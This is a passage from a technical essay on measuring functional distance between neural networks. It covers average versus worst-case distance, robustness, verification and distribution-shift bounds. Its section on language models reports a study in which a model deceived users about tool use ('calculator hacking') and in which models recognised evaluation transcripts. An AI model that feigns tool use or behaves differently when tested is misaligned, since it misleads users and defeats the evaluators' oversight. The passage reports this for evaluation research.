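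The summary can be larger than the data, because the covariance of d input values has d² entries. For inputs of 3,000 values and ten classes, Dhawan and colleagues calculate that the summary takes 44 per cent more memory than a typical method that stores 200 examples, but for 1,000 values and 50 classes it takes 98 per cent less. Keeping only the variance of each input value takes about as much memory as two examples per task, and this version still scored 96.4 per cent on permuted MNIST.

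Others keep some examples but choose them carefully. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) describes a 2020 method, FROMP, that penalises changes on a small set of memorable past inputs, and related methods that pick inputs by the network's uncertainty. *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (2024) uses a small set of representative inputs in place of the missing data. *InTAct* (2025) limits changes across the regions of hidden-unit values that past inputs reached, and allows more change farther away. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) applies a functional penalty when adapting a trained network to new data, aiming to keep it accurate on unfamiliar inputs too.

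Picking memorable or uncertain inputs already departs from the deployment distribution, since it gives hard cases more weight than users do.

### Language models on realistic prompts

Updated and distilled models often have a different architecture from the original. Their weights then can't be compared, as *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) points out, so the comparison has to use their outputs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most likely token from a compressed copy of the model Qwen3-8B differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9 per cent. The 15 prompts ranged from code to everyday questions, but they are a small sample of anyone's use.

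*QUASAR* (2026) tested models compressed to two bits per weight on 128 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another language model judged whether the original or compressed model gave the better response, which measures quality rather than distance. It preferred the originals' responses by an average of 0.30 for one compressed model and 0.46 for another, on a scale where 1 means that the original always wins.

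The meaning of a distance also depends on the kind of text used to measure it. Felicio found that the same KL divergence corresponded to fewer changed tokens on mathematics problems than on natural text. On the mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence. For a single model, the number of changed tokens per unit of the square root of KL divergence varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between collections of text. A distance measured on benchmark text may therefore mislead someone whose users write a different kind of text.

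The largest test of realistic inputs comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. Automated graders checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the newer model's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026.

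The most relevant comparison for choosing P is between replayed conversations and prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. (The 92 per cent covers only the categories that both methods could predict; across all categories the replayed conversations scored 84 per cent.) The comparison favours ordinary conversations because the quantity to predict is a frequency in ordinary use, and stress tests also serve other purposes. The result still matters because people do read stress tests as forecasts.

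For GPT-5.4, predictions from the replayed conversations were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they were closer in 8. Their largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

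Two models' misbehaviour rates limit a functional distance between them, just as error rates limit disagreement, but they don't give its exact value. If the rate rises from 2 to 3 per thousand, the old and new models differ in whether they misbehave on between 1 and 5 conversations per thousand. A company that wants the exact figure has to compare the two models' responses to each conversation. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for correctness using the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

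Realistic prompts have a further advantage with language models, which can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. A small distance on test prompts may therefore not hold in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use.

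### The deployment distribution is unknown and drifts

Measuring d_P requires only samples from P, so it is possible even when nobody can write down the distribution, as with conversations with a chatbot. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow traffic, in which a company copies live requests to a candidate model and records its outputs without showing them to users. These requests are samples from the current P.

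Next month's requests may differ, though, and Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the causes. In their data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions in the same period may explain part of this. Replacing the model can also shift the input distribution P, because users reply to what the model writes. Replaying one response per conversation misses this effect, but early trials with longer exchanges brought no clear improvement.

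When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, they found that the largest misses came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live product. Using older conversations would not, by itself, have put any prediction off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical prediction was then off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent data, and the predictions were right about which of two models behaved better 64 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing, which matters because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations.

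Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose their inputs in response to the model. Last month's traffic is little help in predicting how often a trigger will appear once somebody has found it. Zhao and colleagues leave malicious attacks out of their proposal because a distribution can hardly predict what attackers will do.

### Frequency is not harm

A chatbot may receive one question about a drug overdose for every thousand about recipes, and a wrong answer to the first can kill. The natural reply is to weight each input by its cost. Let c(x) be the harm that one unit of output difference does on input x, and let C be the average of c(x) under P. Then

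E_{x∼P} [ c(x) · |f(x) − g(x)| ] = C · d_Q(f,g), where Q(x) = P(x) · c(x) / C

Under Q, the probability of each input is its original probability times its harm weight, divided by C so that the probabilities sum to one. C is the same for every pair of networks, so it doesn't affect which pair is closer. Weighting inputs by harm therefore amounts to choosing another distribution.

In the payment example, suppose an error on the rare kind of payment costs 1,000 times as much as an error on any other. Then C = 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.999, and the rare kind has probability 1/1.999 under Q, or almost exactly one half. Q is then nearly the same as the distribution after criminals discover the rare kind, under which h is fifty times closer to f than g is. A cost ratio of just over 10 is enough to make h closer to f than g is.

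Conversely, choosing any Q whose support lies within that of P is equivalent to keeping P and treating an error on input x as serious in proportion to the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). Someone who tests on rare medical questions and someone who tests on typical traffic may therefore agree about what users ask and disagree only about how serious different errors are.

Weighting inputs by cost keeps the principle that expected harm is what counts, but the frequencies in the traffic logs are then not enough to choose the inputs. Somebody has to supply the costs, because they can't be learned from traffic data. An input that has probability zero under P still gets no weight, however large its finite cost. The weighting can be converted to a single Q only when the cost depends on the input alone. If letting a fraudulent payment through costs more than blocking an honest one, the weight depends on which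 way g errs, and Q would differ from one candidate network to the next. The costs then belong in the measure of output difference.

Sampling from another distribution can also reduce the number of inputs needed to measure rare differences. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. With payments, one could draw half the sample from the rare kind and multiply each gap on those payments by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A sample of 300 would then contain about 150 rare payments, and the estimate of d_P(f,g) would be near 0.001. But this requires knowing which payments to look for, and not knowing this is part of what makes a trigger dangerous.

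If we don't know how much each input matters, a cautious evaluator could look for the largest d_Q that any weighting of the inputs can give. Putting all the weight where the networks differ most gives this maximum, which is the worst-case distance over the support of P.

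## The case for the worst case

Criminals who want a fraudulent payment to go through try many and keep what works, so the payments they submit are not random draws from P. Suppose g, the replacement fraud scorer that differs from f on one payment in a thousand, gives those rare payments a score of 0 where f gives 1, and both give every other payment a score above 0. A criminal with access to g draws 1,000 payments from P and submits the one that g scores lowest. With probability 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, the draw contains at least one of the rare payments, and the criminal submits one of them. If Q is the distribution of submitted payments, d_Q(f,g) is about 0.63, although d_P(f,g) is 0.001. With 5,000 draws, d_Q(f,g) exceeds 0.99. The same search against h never finds a gap above 0.01, because h differs from f by 0.01 everywhere.

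This is a crude attack, and someone who can compute how g's score responds to each part of the input may need far fewer attempts. Engineers run the same kind of search, without any malice, when they generate thousands of designs by computer and build the one that a network rates highest. The search favours designs that the network overrates. In both cases the inputs depend on g, so a distribution chosen before anyone saw g is a poor guide to them.

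The alternative is to bound whatever a search could find. For a set S of inputs, the worst-case distance is

M_S(f,g) = max_{x∈S} |f(x) − g(x)|

The worst-case distance M_S(f,g) is the largest distance between the outputs of f and g on any input in S (or the least upper bound, if no single input attains it). For every distribution Q that produces only inputs in S, d_Q(f,g) is at most M_S(f,g). The worst-case distance obeys the triangle inequality, as d_P does, and it is zero only if the networks agree on every input in S. If S contains every kind of payment, g is at distance 1 from f and h is at distance 0.01.

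The drawback of M_S is that it ignores how often errors occur. A network that is off by 1 on one payment in a billion is as far from f as a network that is off by 1 on every payment.

### Small changes to an input

Most research on worst cases compares a network with itself. It grew out of adversarial examples. The effect of a fixed alteration, such as blur, can be measured with d_P, but an attacker picks a different alteration for each image. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the corresponding distance is

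E_{x∼P} max_{‖u‖≤ε} |g(x + u) − g(x)|

where u is the change to the image and ‖u‖ is the largest change to any one pixel value. This is the largest distance under P between g and any version of g that first alters its inputs within the limit. It takes the maximum over alterations but still averages over images, so P has not gone away. With labels in place of scores, it becomes the share of images whose label an attacker can change.

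*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines a classifier as locally robust at an image if it gives the correct label to every input within ε of that image. Global robustness has no reference image. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a network globally robust over a set of inputs S if any two inputs in S within ε of each other give outputs within a tolerance τ. They check this by making two copies of the network, feeding them inputs at most ε apart, and looking for the largest difference between the outputs.

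The robustness of the network g(x) = x + 50·max(0, x − 1) from the first section depends on S. Changing an input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01 if S runs from 0 to 1, but by as much as 0.51 if S runs from 0 to 2.

### From the average to the maximum

Several measures lie between d_P and M_S. One family replaces the square and square root in the root mean square distance with a kth power and kth root, for k above 2. In the payment example, g is then at a distance of 0.001^(1/k) from f, which is 0.5 at k = 10 and 0.93 at k = 100, while h stays at 0.01. However, it is hard to say what k = 10 means in practice.

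Averaging over the worst fraction of inputs is easier to interpret. This means ranking the inputs by gap, keeping the worst fraction α and averaging the gaps there. (In finance this is known as conditional value at risk.) For α = 0.01, the rare kind makes up a tenth of the payments kept, so g's distance is 0.1. At α = 0.001 it is 1. At α = 0.1 it is 0.01, the same as h's, so h is closer to f than g is whenever α is below 0.1. The result equals the largest d_Q over all distributions Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds 1/α, so inputs outside the support of P still have no effect on the result.

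A third approach takes the largest expected difference over all distributions near P, including some that produce inputs P never does:

max over Q with W(P,Q) ≤ ρ of E_{x∼Q} |f(x) − g(x)|

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one has to move inputs to turn P into Q:

W(P,Q) = min E ‖x − x′‖

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing inputs x from P with inputs x′ from Q. The distributions within the radius ρ form a Wasserstein ball. The radius is a budget for moving inputs. A radius of 0.01 pays for moving every input by 0.01, or one input in a hundred by 1, or one in ten thousand by 100.

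Suppose an ordinary payment must move a distance of 1 to become one of the rare kind. A budget of 0.01 is then enough to convert one payment in a hundred, which raises the probability of the rare kind from 0.001 to 0.011. The largest expected difference between f and g is therefore 0.011, just above the 0.01 for h.

| Measure | Distance of g from f | Distance of h from f |
|---|---|---|
| Average (d_P) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
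| Power 2 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| Power 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst 1 per cent | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Largest average within Wasserstein radius 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Maximum (M_S) | 1 | 0.01 |

The ball includes distributions with inputs outside the support of P, which can greatly increase the worst-case difference. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 50·max(0, x − 1) again, with P uniform between 0 and 1, so that d_P(f,g) = 0. The gap grows by 50 for each unit beyond 1. If a budget of 0.01 is shared across all inputs, the most damaging change is to move a tiny fraction of those near 1 very far, which brings the expected difference as close as one likes to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If no single input may move by more than 0.01, only inputs above 0.99 can pass 1, and the expected difference is at most 0.0025, which is 200 times smaller.

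If the gap between f and g changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the largest expected difference in the ball is at most d_P(f,g) + Lρ. But someone has to choose ρ and decide how to measure distance between inputs. Under most measures, deleting "not" from a sentence is a small edit, even though it can reverse the meaning.

### Requiring robustness only with high probability

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are the wrong standard when nobody is attacking. Local robustness can be too strong, because a network can fail the test on a nearby input that will practically never occur, and too weak, because it guarantees nothing about images that nobody checked. They define global robustness as the same output for any two inputs within a set distance, and expect most real networks to violate it. A classifier that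 uses two labels on a connected region always violates it, because inputs on either side of the boundary between the labels can be arbitrarily close together.

Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, draws pairs of inputs from the data:

Pr_{x,x′∼P}( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − η

For all but a fraction η of input pairs within distance r of each other, the outputs must be at most k times as far apart as the inputs. With k = 2, r = 0.1 and η = 0.01, two inputs 0.05 apart should give outputs at most 0.1 apart, and at most 1% of the pairs within 0.1 of each other may exceed their limit.

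Mangal and colleagues propose checking the condition by running two copies of the network side by side and computing a region certain to contain every pair of inputs that breaks the rule. They would then sample pairs from this region, discard those that are too far apart, and weight the rest by their probability under P. The weighting works like the correction for oversampling rare payments. The 2019 paper reports no experiments.

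A follow-up, *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), takes P from a generative model, a network trained to produce inputs like those in the data. It implements the central step, which bounds how steeply f can change within a box of inputs and how much probability the box holds, but only sketches the full search for a proof. It also explains that with η = 0 and no limit on r, the condition becomes the worst-case one, the ordinary Lipschitz condition that outputs never differ by more than k times the distance between inputs, at least within the support of P.

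With η above zero, the property again allows rare failures. A network that breaks the rule on one close pair in a thousand passes at η = 0.01, and an attacker needs only that pair. Mangal and colleagues intend the property for settings without attackers, so this is a limit on its use rather than a mistake. A more practical worry is that two independently drawn images seldom have similar pixel values, so the guarantee may depend on an unusual part of the data, such as near-duplicates.

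### How much change each input withstands

Another approach is to fix the change in the output and measure how much the input has to change to produce it. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) does this for each image. An image's critical ε is the largest perturbation size at which the network's label provably stays correct, so a slightly larger perturbation can change the label. The network's robustness distribution is the spread of these values over many images.

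Their main experiment used 12 networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. None of the networks had been trained to resist attacks. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and for each network kept those it classified correctly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they searched 200 perturbation sizes between 0.001 and 0.399 by repeated halving. At each step they used a verifier either to prove that no harmful perturbation of that size existed or to find one. They ran two of these queries at a time, each with a one-hour limit. On the training images, the search took about three and a half hours of processor time per image and network.

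Robustness at a single ε can mislead, because the ranking of networks can change with ε. At ε = 0.012, one network withstood every perturbation on all of its training images and another did so on 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, the first did so on only 49 per cent and the second on 66 per cent. Images that were fragile for one network were not always fragile for another. The rank correlation of critical values between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

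For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Each test used at most 100 images, so this is modest evidence that the values are log-normal. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which suggests that the results carry over to new images of the same kind.

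Bosman and colleagues also retrained networks on adversarial examples. This generally raised the critical values but often lowered accuracy. The accuracy of one network for GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, fell from 80 per cent to about 60. For most of the retrained networks, the critical values no longer fitted a log-normal distribution, and verification took longer. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, the method gave no result for between 30 and 62 per cent of the images for one network, depending on the training method.

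A full distribution is awkward for choosing between two networks. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues reduce it to the perturbation size that a chosen share of images withstand, such as 95 per cent. They needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks when they assumed a log-normal distribution, and at least 200 without that assumption. The margin is less strict than a maximum because it does not depend on how fragile the remaining 5 per cent are. It does depend on the starting images, and therefore on P.

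### Proving that two networks stay close

Testing can show that M_S is large but usually not that it is small, because S has far too many inputs to try. Formal verification instead looks for a proof that covers all of S. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish two properties one might want to prove about a reference model f and its replacement g. The first is that their outputs differ by less than a tolerance τ throughout S, which bounds M_S(f,g). The second, which neither implies nor follows from the first, is that they give the same label throughout S. This makes the disagreement rate zero under every distribution on S.

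Both are hard to prove. For ReLU networks, the two problems are coNP-complete. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved this for the tolerance in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), and Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved it for the labels. Running both networks on a counterexample is enough to confirm it, but every known method for ruling out all counterexamples can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the networks. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so 50 units allow up to 2^50 combinations, about a million billion.

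Verifiers avoid going through them all by computing bounds. Let S run from 0 to 1, and let

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) and g(x) = 2.02·max(0, x).

A verifier that bounds each network separately finds that f lies between 0 and 2 and g between 0 and 2.02. From those ranges alone, the gap could be as large as 2.02. Differential verification tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer, much as Dhawan and colleagues do when they estimate an average difference without the old data. The outgoing weights differ by 0.02 and the unit's value is at most 1, so the gap is at most 0.02. When a unit may be active on some inputs and inactive on others, the verifier uses a range wider than the true one. If the final bound is too loose, it splits S and computes a new bound for each part.

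Teuber and colleagues tested this method on pruned networks, which have had weights or units removed to make them faster. On digit-reading networks, the method proved closeness within the tolerance in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best competing tool, though it found fewer counterexamples. Each region contained small alterations of a single image. Following the difference between the networks did not help to prove that their labels match. Pruning almost always changes some labels in a large region, so they propose requiring matching labels only where the reference model is confident. Under this requirement, the method produced 77 proofs for networks that classify particle jets at the CERN physics laboratory, compared with 18 for a general-purpose verifier. For three of the networks, both tools' proofs covered only inputs to which the reference model gave a confidence of at least 99.99999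 per cent.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts the same technique to compare a network with a perturbed version of itself. In a study from the same year, Fukuda and colleagues tried to settle 817 global robustness problems on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An existing method solved 115 and their own solved another 204, leaving 498 open. The "global" region was also small in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, where no pixel could differ from its value in a chosen image by more than 12/256 of its range.

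Modern language models have billions of weights. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports checks that finish within minutes on Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion. But these checks compare two implementations of the same model, for example before and after engineers split the computation across several chips, so a tool can match the operations without having to bound the effect of different weights. For two large models with different weights, the practical option is to search for inputs that produce a large gap between their outputs. The largest gap found is a lower bound on M_S, and a search that finds nothing may have been too weak. For compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) offers an option between search and proof, a certificate of similarity that holds with a stated probability.

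### Which inputs belong in the set

One objection to M_S is that the maximum may occur on an input that nobody would ever produce. Suppose the rare payments on which g goes wrong have negative amounts, and the bank's software rejects such payments before they reach the network. h is still a hundred times closer to f than g is when M_S covers all possible numbers, even though g would never give a wrong score in use. Without a limit on the inputs, the maximum can even be infinite, as it is for the functions x and x + 50·max(0, x − 1).

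The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls agreement between two image classifiers on every possible input "highly unlikely in practice". It instead takes a finite sample of images and requires the two networks to agree only on versions of those images that differ slightly in brightness from the originals. This still covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them look like something in the sample.

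How well a restriction works depends on the problem. Fukuda and colleagues also verified networks for aircraft collision avoidance, whose inputs are a few physical quantities, so S could follow the operating ranges in the original benchmark. Images have no such natural limits. The usual choice is a small ball around each picture in a data set, but Teuber and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that such balls need not be meaningful. The ball around a photograph of a street excludes a photograph of the same street at dusk and consists mostly of images with faint speckle that no camera would record. The support of P would be a better choice, but a sample from P is not enough to determine where the support ends.

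Against attackers, S should contain every input they can submit, however unlikely it is under P. The bank can define S by a rule, such as including every payment its software accepts. S also takes less information to specify than P, because it depends only on which inputs are possible, not on how often each occurs.

But each decision about which inputs to include then matters more. Leaving out the rare kind of payment changes d_P(f,g) from 0.001 to 0, but it changes M_S(f,g) from 1 to 0. Restricting S therefore makes the result depend on the choice of inputs again, and a single input at the edge of S can decide it. A broad rule protects against leaving out an unknown trigger, but someone still has to find the trigger, or prove that there is none, in a set too large to search.

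## The case for several chosen distributions

The rare kind of payment barely affects an average over everyday payments, and a maximum doesn't depend on how often anything happens. The bank could instead list the situations that worry it, choose an input distribution to represent each one, and report the distance under all of them. Suppose it lists everyday traffic (P); the holiday season, when four payments in a thousand are of the rare kind; and a fraud wave (Q), when half are. Network g, which differs from f by 1 on the rare kind only, is then at distances of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.5 from f. Network h, which differs from f by 0.01 on every payment, is at a distance of 0.01 under all three distributions.

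On this view, each figure concerns a different risk, so the bank should report all three. g is the better replacement in everyday traffic and over the holidays, and h is better in a fraud wave. Anyone who wants a single figure can still compute it from the list. If a distribution R draws from Q₁ with probability a₁, from Q₂ with probability a₂, and so on, then

d_R(f,g) = a₁·d_{Q₁}(f,g) + a₂·d_{Q₂}(f,g) + … + a_k·d_{Q_k}(f,g)

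If a fraction a of the year's payments comes from fraud waves and the rest from everyday traffic, g's distance is 0.5a + 0.001(1 − a). This exceeds h's distance of 0.01 when a is above about 1.8 per cent, or six to seven days' worth of payments a year.

A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the largest distance measured on any listed distribution is an upper limit for every mixture of them. People who disagree about how common fraud waves are can still agree on that limit. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses mixtures in a similar way to train a classifier on several sources of data. Its guarantee can be much tighter when some mixture of the sources resembles the target distribution more closely than any single source does.

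Measuring under several distributions takes more work than measuring under one, but a small distance under P does not guarantee a small distance under the others.

### How far a distance can grow

Suppose P can produce every input that Q can, and let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio. Then

d_Q(f,g) = Σ_x Q(x)·|f(x) − g(x)| = Σ_x P(x)·w(x)·|f(x) − g(x)| = E_{x∼P} [ w(x)·|f(x) − g(x)| ]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Replacing w(x) by its largest value gives

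d_Q(f,g) ≤ (max w)·d_P(f,g)

In the fraud wave, the rare kind of payment is 500 times as likely as in everyday traffic, and every other payment is about half as likely. The bound for g is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, which is exactly its distance from f under Q, because g differs from f only where the density ratio is largest. The bound for h is 500 × 0.01 = 5, which is useless because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

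The factor depends on the direction. No payment is more than twice as likely in everyday traffic as in the fraud wave (0.999/0.5 ≈ 2), so doubling a distance measured in the fraud wave gives an upper limit on the distance in everyday traffic. A limit in the other direction requires multiplying by 500. This favours test distributions that include plenty of every kind of input. If a test draws equally from k distributions, the distance under any one of them is at most k times the distance measured in the test.

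For inputs with many parts, the largest density ratio can be very large even when the shift looks mild. Suppose a payment has 100 independent features, and each has one value that is 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P. A payment with all 100 of these values is then 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely under Q as under P.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends less on the extremes. It states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

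d_Q(f,g) ≤ √( E_{x∼P} w(x)² ) · r_P(f,g)

where r_P is the root mean square distance. In the example, the average of w² is about 250 and its root is 15.8. This gives 15.8 × 0.0316 ≈ 0.5 for g and 15.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.16 for h. The bound can be finite even when w has no largest value.

It also has a sharper version. Because w averages 1 under P, the change in distance equals the average of (w − 1) times the amount by which each gap exceeds the average gap. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to that product gives

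|d_Q(f,g) − d_P(f,g)| ≤ √( E_{x∼P} w(x)² − 1 ) · σ_P

where σ_P is the standard deviation of |f(x) − g(x)| under P. For g, the right side is 15.79 × 0.0316 ≈ 0.499, which is exactly how much its distance grows. The gap between f and h never varies, so σ_P is zero and h's distance stays at 0.01 under every Q within the support of P. Anyone who estimates d_P can get σ_P from the same sample. But a trigger that the sample misses is missing from both.

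A third bound uses the total variation between the input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If no gap exceeds B, then

d_Q(f,g) ≤ d_P(f,g) + B·TV(P,Q)

The set with the largest difference here is the rare kind, so TV(P,Q) = 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499. With B = 1, the bound is 0.5 for g and 0.509 for h. In his lecture slides *Domain Adaptation*, Mohri proves a version with twice the total variation, then asks whether it is informative. In his example, the rate at which two classifiers disagree changes by the same amount as the probability of the region where they disagree, whereas the bound allows for the region whose probability changes most.

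| Upper limit on the distance in a fraud wave | g | h |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, sharper version | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Total variation, with gaps of at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.509 |
| Actual distance | 0.5 | 0.01 |

All of these bounds require knowing how P and Q differ. The bank can calculate that here only because the example states the probabilities.

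### When Q leaves the support of P

The density-ratio and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds fail if Q produces inputs that P never does, and no other formula based only on P, Q and d_P can replace them. The first section's example shows why if we replace its 50 with a positive constant c, so that f(x) = x and g(x) = x + c·max(0, x − 1). With P uniform between 0 and 1 and Q uniform between 0 and 2, d_P(f,g) is zero for every c, while d_Q(f,g) = c/4, which exceeds any proposed limit when c is large enough.

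A bound therefore needs an assumption about the networks. One option is to assume that their outputs are limited, which makes the total-variation bound work outside the support. If 95 per cent of inputs still follow P and the other 5 per cent are new, the distance grows by at most 0.05·B. But the networks could still differ by the full B on every new input, so if all the inputs are new, the bound allows any distance that the output limit allows. Assuming instead a limit on how steeply the gap can change gives the bound used for distributions near P in the previous section. In this example with c = 50, it allows a distance of up to 25 when the true distance is 12.5.

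### Restricting the class of classifiers

Ben-David and colleagues instead assume that the classifiers belong to a known class H, such as all classifiers that draw a straight line between two labels. They define the HΔH divergence as twice the largest change in disagreement rate over all pairs in the class:

d_HΔH(P,Q) = 2 · max_{f,g∈H} |D_P(f,g) − D_Q(f,g)|

The symbol Δ stands for the symmetric difference, which here means the set of inputs that two classifiers label differently. For any f and g in H,

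D_Q(f,g) ≤ D_P(f,g) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q)

The bound follows directly from the definition of the divergence, but it is useful because one value covers every pair of classifiers in H. The divergence can also be small when P and Q have no inputs in common. Let P choose evenly among 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.998, and let Q choose evenly among 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999. Let H contain the classifiers that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. Two of these classifiers disagree only on inputs between their thresholds. The numbers of P's 500 points and Q's 500 points in that interval differ by at most one, so the disagreement rates differ by at most 0.002. Two classifiers that disagree on 3 per cent of inputs under P must therefore disagree on between 2.8 and 3.2 per cent under Q, even though the total variation between P and Q is 1, its maximum.

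The result depends on H being simple. If H also includes a classifier that outputs "yes" when the last digit is odd and one that always outputs "no", the divergence rises to 2, its maximum, because these two agree on every input from P and disagree on every input from Q. A large neural network can learn this kind of rule.

The bound also cannot rule out a trigger in a network that belongs to H. Suppose f and g disagree on every payment of the rare kind and on no others. Their disagreement rate rises from 0.001 to 0.5 in a fraud wave, so the divergence is at least 0.998 for any class that contains both. The divergence can be small only if H excludes networks like g, and the bank would then need some other reason to believe that its own network is not like g.

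### From disagreement to error

Ben-David and colleagues use the divergence to limit a classifier's error under Q when all the labelled examples come from P. Write e_P(g) and e_Q(g) for the error rates of g under the two distributions. Their bound is

e_Q(g) ≤ e_P(g) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q) + λ

where λ is the smallest total of the two error rates that any one classifier in H achieves:

λ = min_{s∈H} [ e_P(s) + e_Q(s) ]

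The first term is the error measured on the labelled examples. The second accounts for the change in inputs, and the third, λ, for the possibility that the correct labels follow a different rule under Q. For example, "unpredictable" is usually praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a kettle, so a classifier that relies on the word may do well on books and badly on kitchenware. If some other classifier does well on both, λ is small. If g errs on 5 per cent of inputs under P, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, then g errs on at most 18 per cent under Q.

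The proof applies the triangle inequality twice, with s as the classifier that achieves λ:

e_Q(g) ≤ e_Q(s) + D_Q(g,s)

≤ e_Q(s) + D_P(g,s) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q)

≤ e_Q(s) + e_P(g) + e_P(s) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q)

λ is the sum of the two error rates of s. When the reference model is another network in H rather than the true labelling, the λ term disappears and the simpler bound on D_Q is enough.

A bound of 0.5 or more is useless for two labels, since tossing a coin achieves that error rate. Any of the terms can push it that high. λ does so if the correct labels change too much, and nobody can measure λ without labels from Q. The divergence does so if some pair in H behaves very differently under the two distributions. The bound also needs a further term when one estimates the divergence from samples:

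4·√( (2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tested classifiers with v = 1,601, using at most 6,000 unlabelled inputs from each source. With 6,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, this term alone is about 9, although the error rate it helps to bound can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require about 98 million inputs from each distribution. Large neural networks generally have a much higher VC dimension.

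In the experiment, classifiers had to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones for five kinds of product, including books, DVDs and clothing. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, so they estimated the distance between two kinds of product by training a classifier to tell their reviews apart. If the best such classifier misidentifies 20 per cent of the reviews of each kind, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 1.2. With clothing as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5 for both books and DVDs. But the estimates ranked the products correctly, as classifiers trained on reviews of more distant products made more errors on clothing.

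These estimates can also be too low, which is unsafe because a guarantee requires an upper limit on the divergence. A trained classifier gives only a lower limit, since a better classifier might have distinguished the reviews more reliably. Finding the best linear classifier, the kind used in the experiment, is computationally intractable.

### Checking for a shift first

The HΔH divergence covers only disagreement between labels. Mohri describes a generalisation, called the discrepancy, that also works for numerical outputs. When the loss is the absolute difference, the discrepancy is the largest value of |d_P(f,g) − d_Q(f,g)| over all pairs f, g in H.

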